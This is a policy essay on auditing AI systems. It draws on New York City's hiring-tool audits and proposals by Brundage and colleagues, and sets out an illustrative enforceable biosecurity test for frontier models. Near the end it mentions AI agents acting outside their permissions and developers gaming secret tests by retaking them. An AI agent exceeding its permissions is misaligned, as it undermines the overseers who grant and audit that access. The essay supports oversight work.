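The researchers recommend central repositories, preservation of old audits and a standard, accessible format because of the difficulties they had themselves. The audits came as reports, slides and web pages, and the researchers had to copy some tables by hand. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data.

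*Auditing Work* makes four broad recommendations: hold developers accountable and give audits consequences, define terms and measures clearly, set standards for auditors and oversee them, and give auditors better access to data along with legal protection. It also recommends that a regulator host the repository of audits and include contact details and background on each tool. One interviewee suggested requiring vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their software. The paper argues that lawmakers should resolve doubtful definitions in favor of the people a system affects, and should seek their views when consulting on the rules. Few of the public comments on New York's rules discussed what the details would mean for job-seekers.

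Auditors need a legal right to get data from whoever holds it. New York City left vendors out mainly because many are outside its jurisdiction, but a state or national law could bind them directly. *Auditing Work* warns that an auditor who collects data from a system without clear permission may be at risk under US anti-hacking law. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. They would also let an auditor draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already can.

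The evidence on who should pay the auditor is the strongest because it comes from a randomized experiment in Gujarat, although the researchers changed several things at once. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative ways of paying AI auditors by the end of 2026. For the lower assurance levels, they rely on weaker safeguards, such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. AEF-1, a private standard for evaluators, already requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate.

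Protecting honest disclosure is harder to get right. If published results could not be used in any lawsuit, employers would be more willing to post bad ones, but people who had suffered discrimination would lose evidence. A narrower rule could suspend the city's penalties for an employer that published a bad result and fixed the problem within a set time, while leaving applicants free to sue. This rule would encourage less disclosure, because many employers would still fear lawsuits.

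### Rewriting one duty

In December 2026 the White House announced that six AI companies would hire an outside auditor to "monitor model safety". Once a company had hired someone, nobody could prove that it had broken that promise. The table below illustrates how a legislature could turn the phrase into a duty that a regulator can check. The table covers a single risk, and its wording and numbers are invented.

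| Part of the requirement | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The duty applies to every model that a company has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million and no such model must sign a statement confirming this. |
| Property | Whether the model gives meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon |
| Measure | The auditor sends the version due for release 1,000 harmful requests that the developer has never seen. Three biologists judge each answer by a published guide, and the majority decides. |
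| Threshold | The upper end of the 95% range for the share of harmful answers must not exceed 2%. |
| Auditor | The regulator picks an accredited auditor at random and pays it from a fee on developers. The developer must provide access within ten days. |
| Report | The auditor sends the full report to the regulator and the developer on the same day. Within 30 days the regulator publishes it, marking any redactions and stating how many answers the judges could not classify. Old versions stay online. |
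| Consequence | The developer may not release the model until it passes. It pays a penalty for withholding data or making a false statement, but not for failing a first test. |

Suppose the judges find 14 harmful answers in 1,000. The measured rate of 1.4% is below 2%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%, so the model fails. It would pass with 11 harmful answers or fewer. If the law said only that "the rate must not exceed 2%", the developer and the regulator could argue over whether to use the measured rate or the top of the range.

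The rewritten duty is enforceable, but meeting it doesn't establish that the model is safe. If 2% of attempts produce a harmful answer, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A legislature might therefore want a much lower threshold, or a test that allows repeated attempts. Stating a number at least lets people criticize the threshold, which they can't do with "monitor model safety".

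Researchers have no equally direct test for loss of control. A law could instead require the company to make a claim, such as a public count of every incident in which an AI agent acted outside its permissions, with "incident" defined in the law. An auditor with access to the company's logs could check the count.

### Objections

Criteria set too early can lock in a bad measure. This is a risk in the EU, where standards bodies have had to write standards for things for which no good practice exists. But changing criteria late can cause delays and extra work, as one interviewee in *Auditing Work* said happened when New York switched from average scores to the median. A sensible compromise is to put the lasting parts, such as the register and the rules on independence, in the law, and to put measures and thresholds in a document that expires after a year or two unless the regulator renews it.

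Training to the test is a more serious problem, and hiding the test only partly solves it. A regulator can publish the method, the threshold and some sample questions while keeping the other questions secret and replacing them often. That gives companies fair notice of what they have to achieve without giving them the answers. The developer must also be unable to watch the test as it runs. Brundage and colleagues describe a secure system that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried for this purpose, though only with small models not in commercial use. Even secret questions lose their value if a developer can keep retaking the test until a version passes, so the law should require every attempt to be counted and the total published.

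The time and money an audit takes depend on its type. China's test of model output includes a manual check of at least 1,600 answers, which would take about 80 hours at three minutes each. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the state laws on frontier AI. An employer that hires 30 people a year could not reasonably be expected to pay that much, so a law on hiring tools should let employers share the cost of testing a common product, provided that each also reports its own results.

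The shortage of experts may be harder to overcome than the cost. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and barring them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring shareholders from leading an audit but letting them help with a narrow technical question if they disclose their holdings. The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard for auditors to be financially independent. Auditors in other fields often treat getting 10% or 15% of their income from one client as a threat to independence, and a specialist with only five or six possible clients could hardly stay below that. Paying auditors from a central fund would avoid their direct dependence on developers, but it wouldn't increase the number of experts, and assigning auditors at random does little if only two firms are qualified.

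Some people think these difficulties are a reason for governments to wait, which makes sense when better evidence is on the way. But postponing a deadline doesn't produce that evidence. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the EU's AI Act too demanding but still criticizes the 2026 postponement as a largely cosmetic change that only bought time. Lawmakers could create a register now, since it doesn't depend on any measure, while they wait for a good measure of loss of control.

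Others would rely on liability, which lets a court decide after harm occurs whether a company was careless, so nobody has to define safety in advance. This works best when the victim knows what happened and the company can pay. A rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked them low. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion in damage, it can't compensate most of the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

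Compulsory insurance would deal with part of that. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage for those risks. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have its own reasons to check a developer's claims, and might hire an auditor that the developer did not choose.
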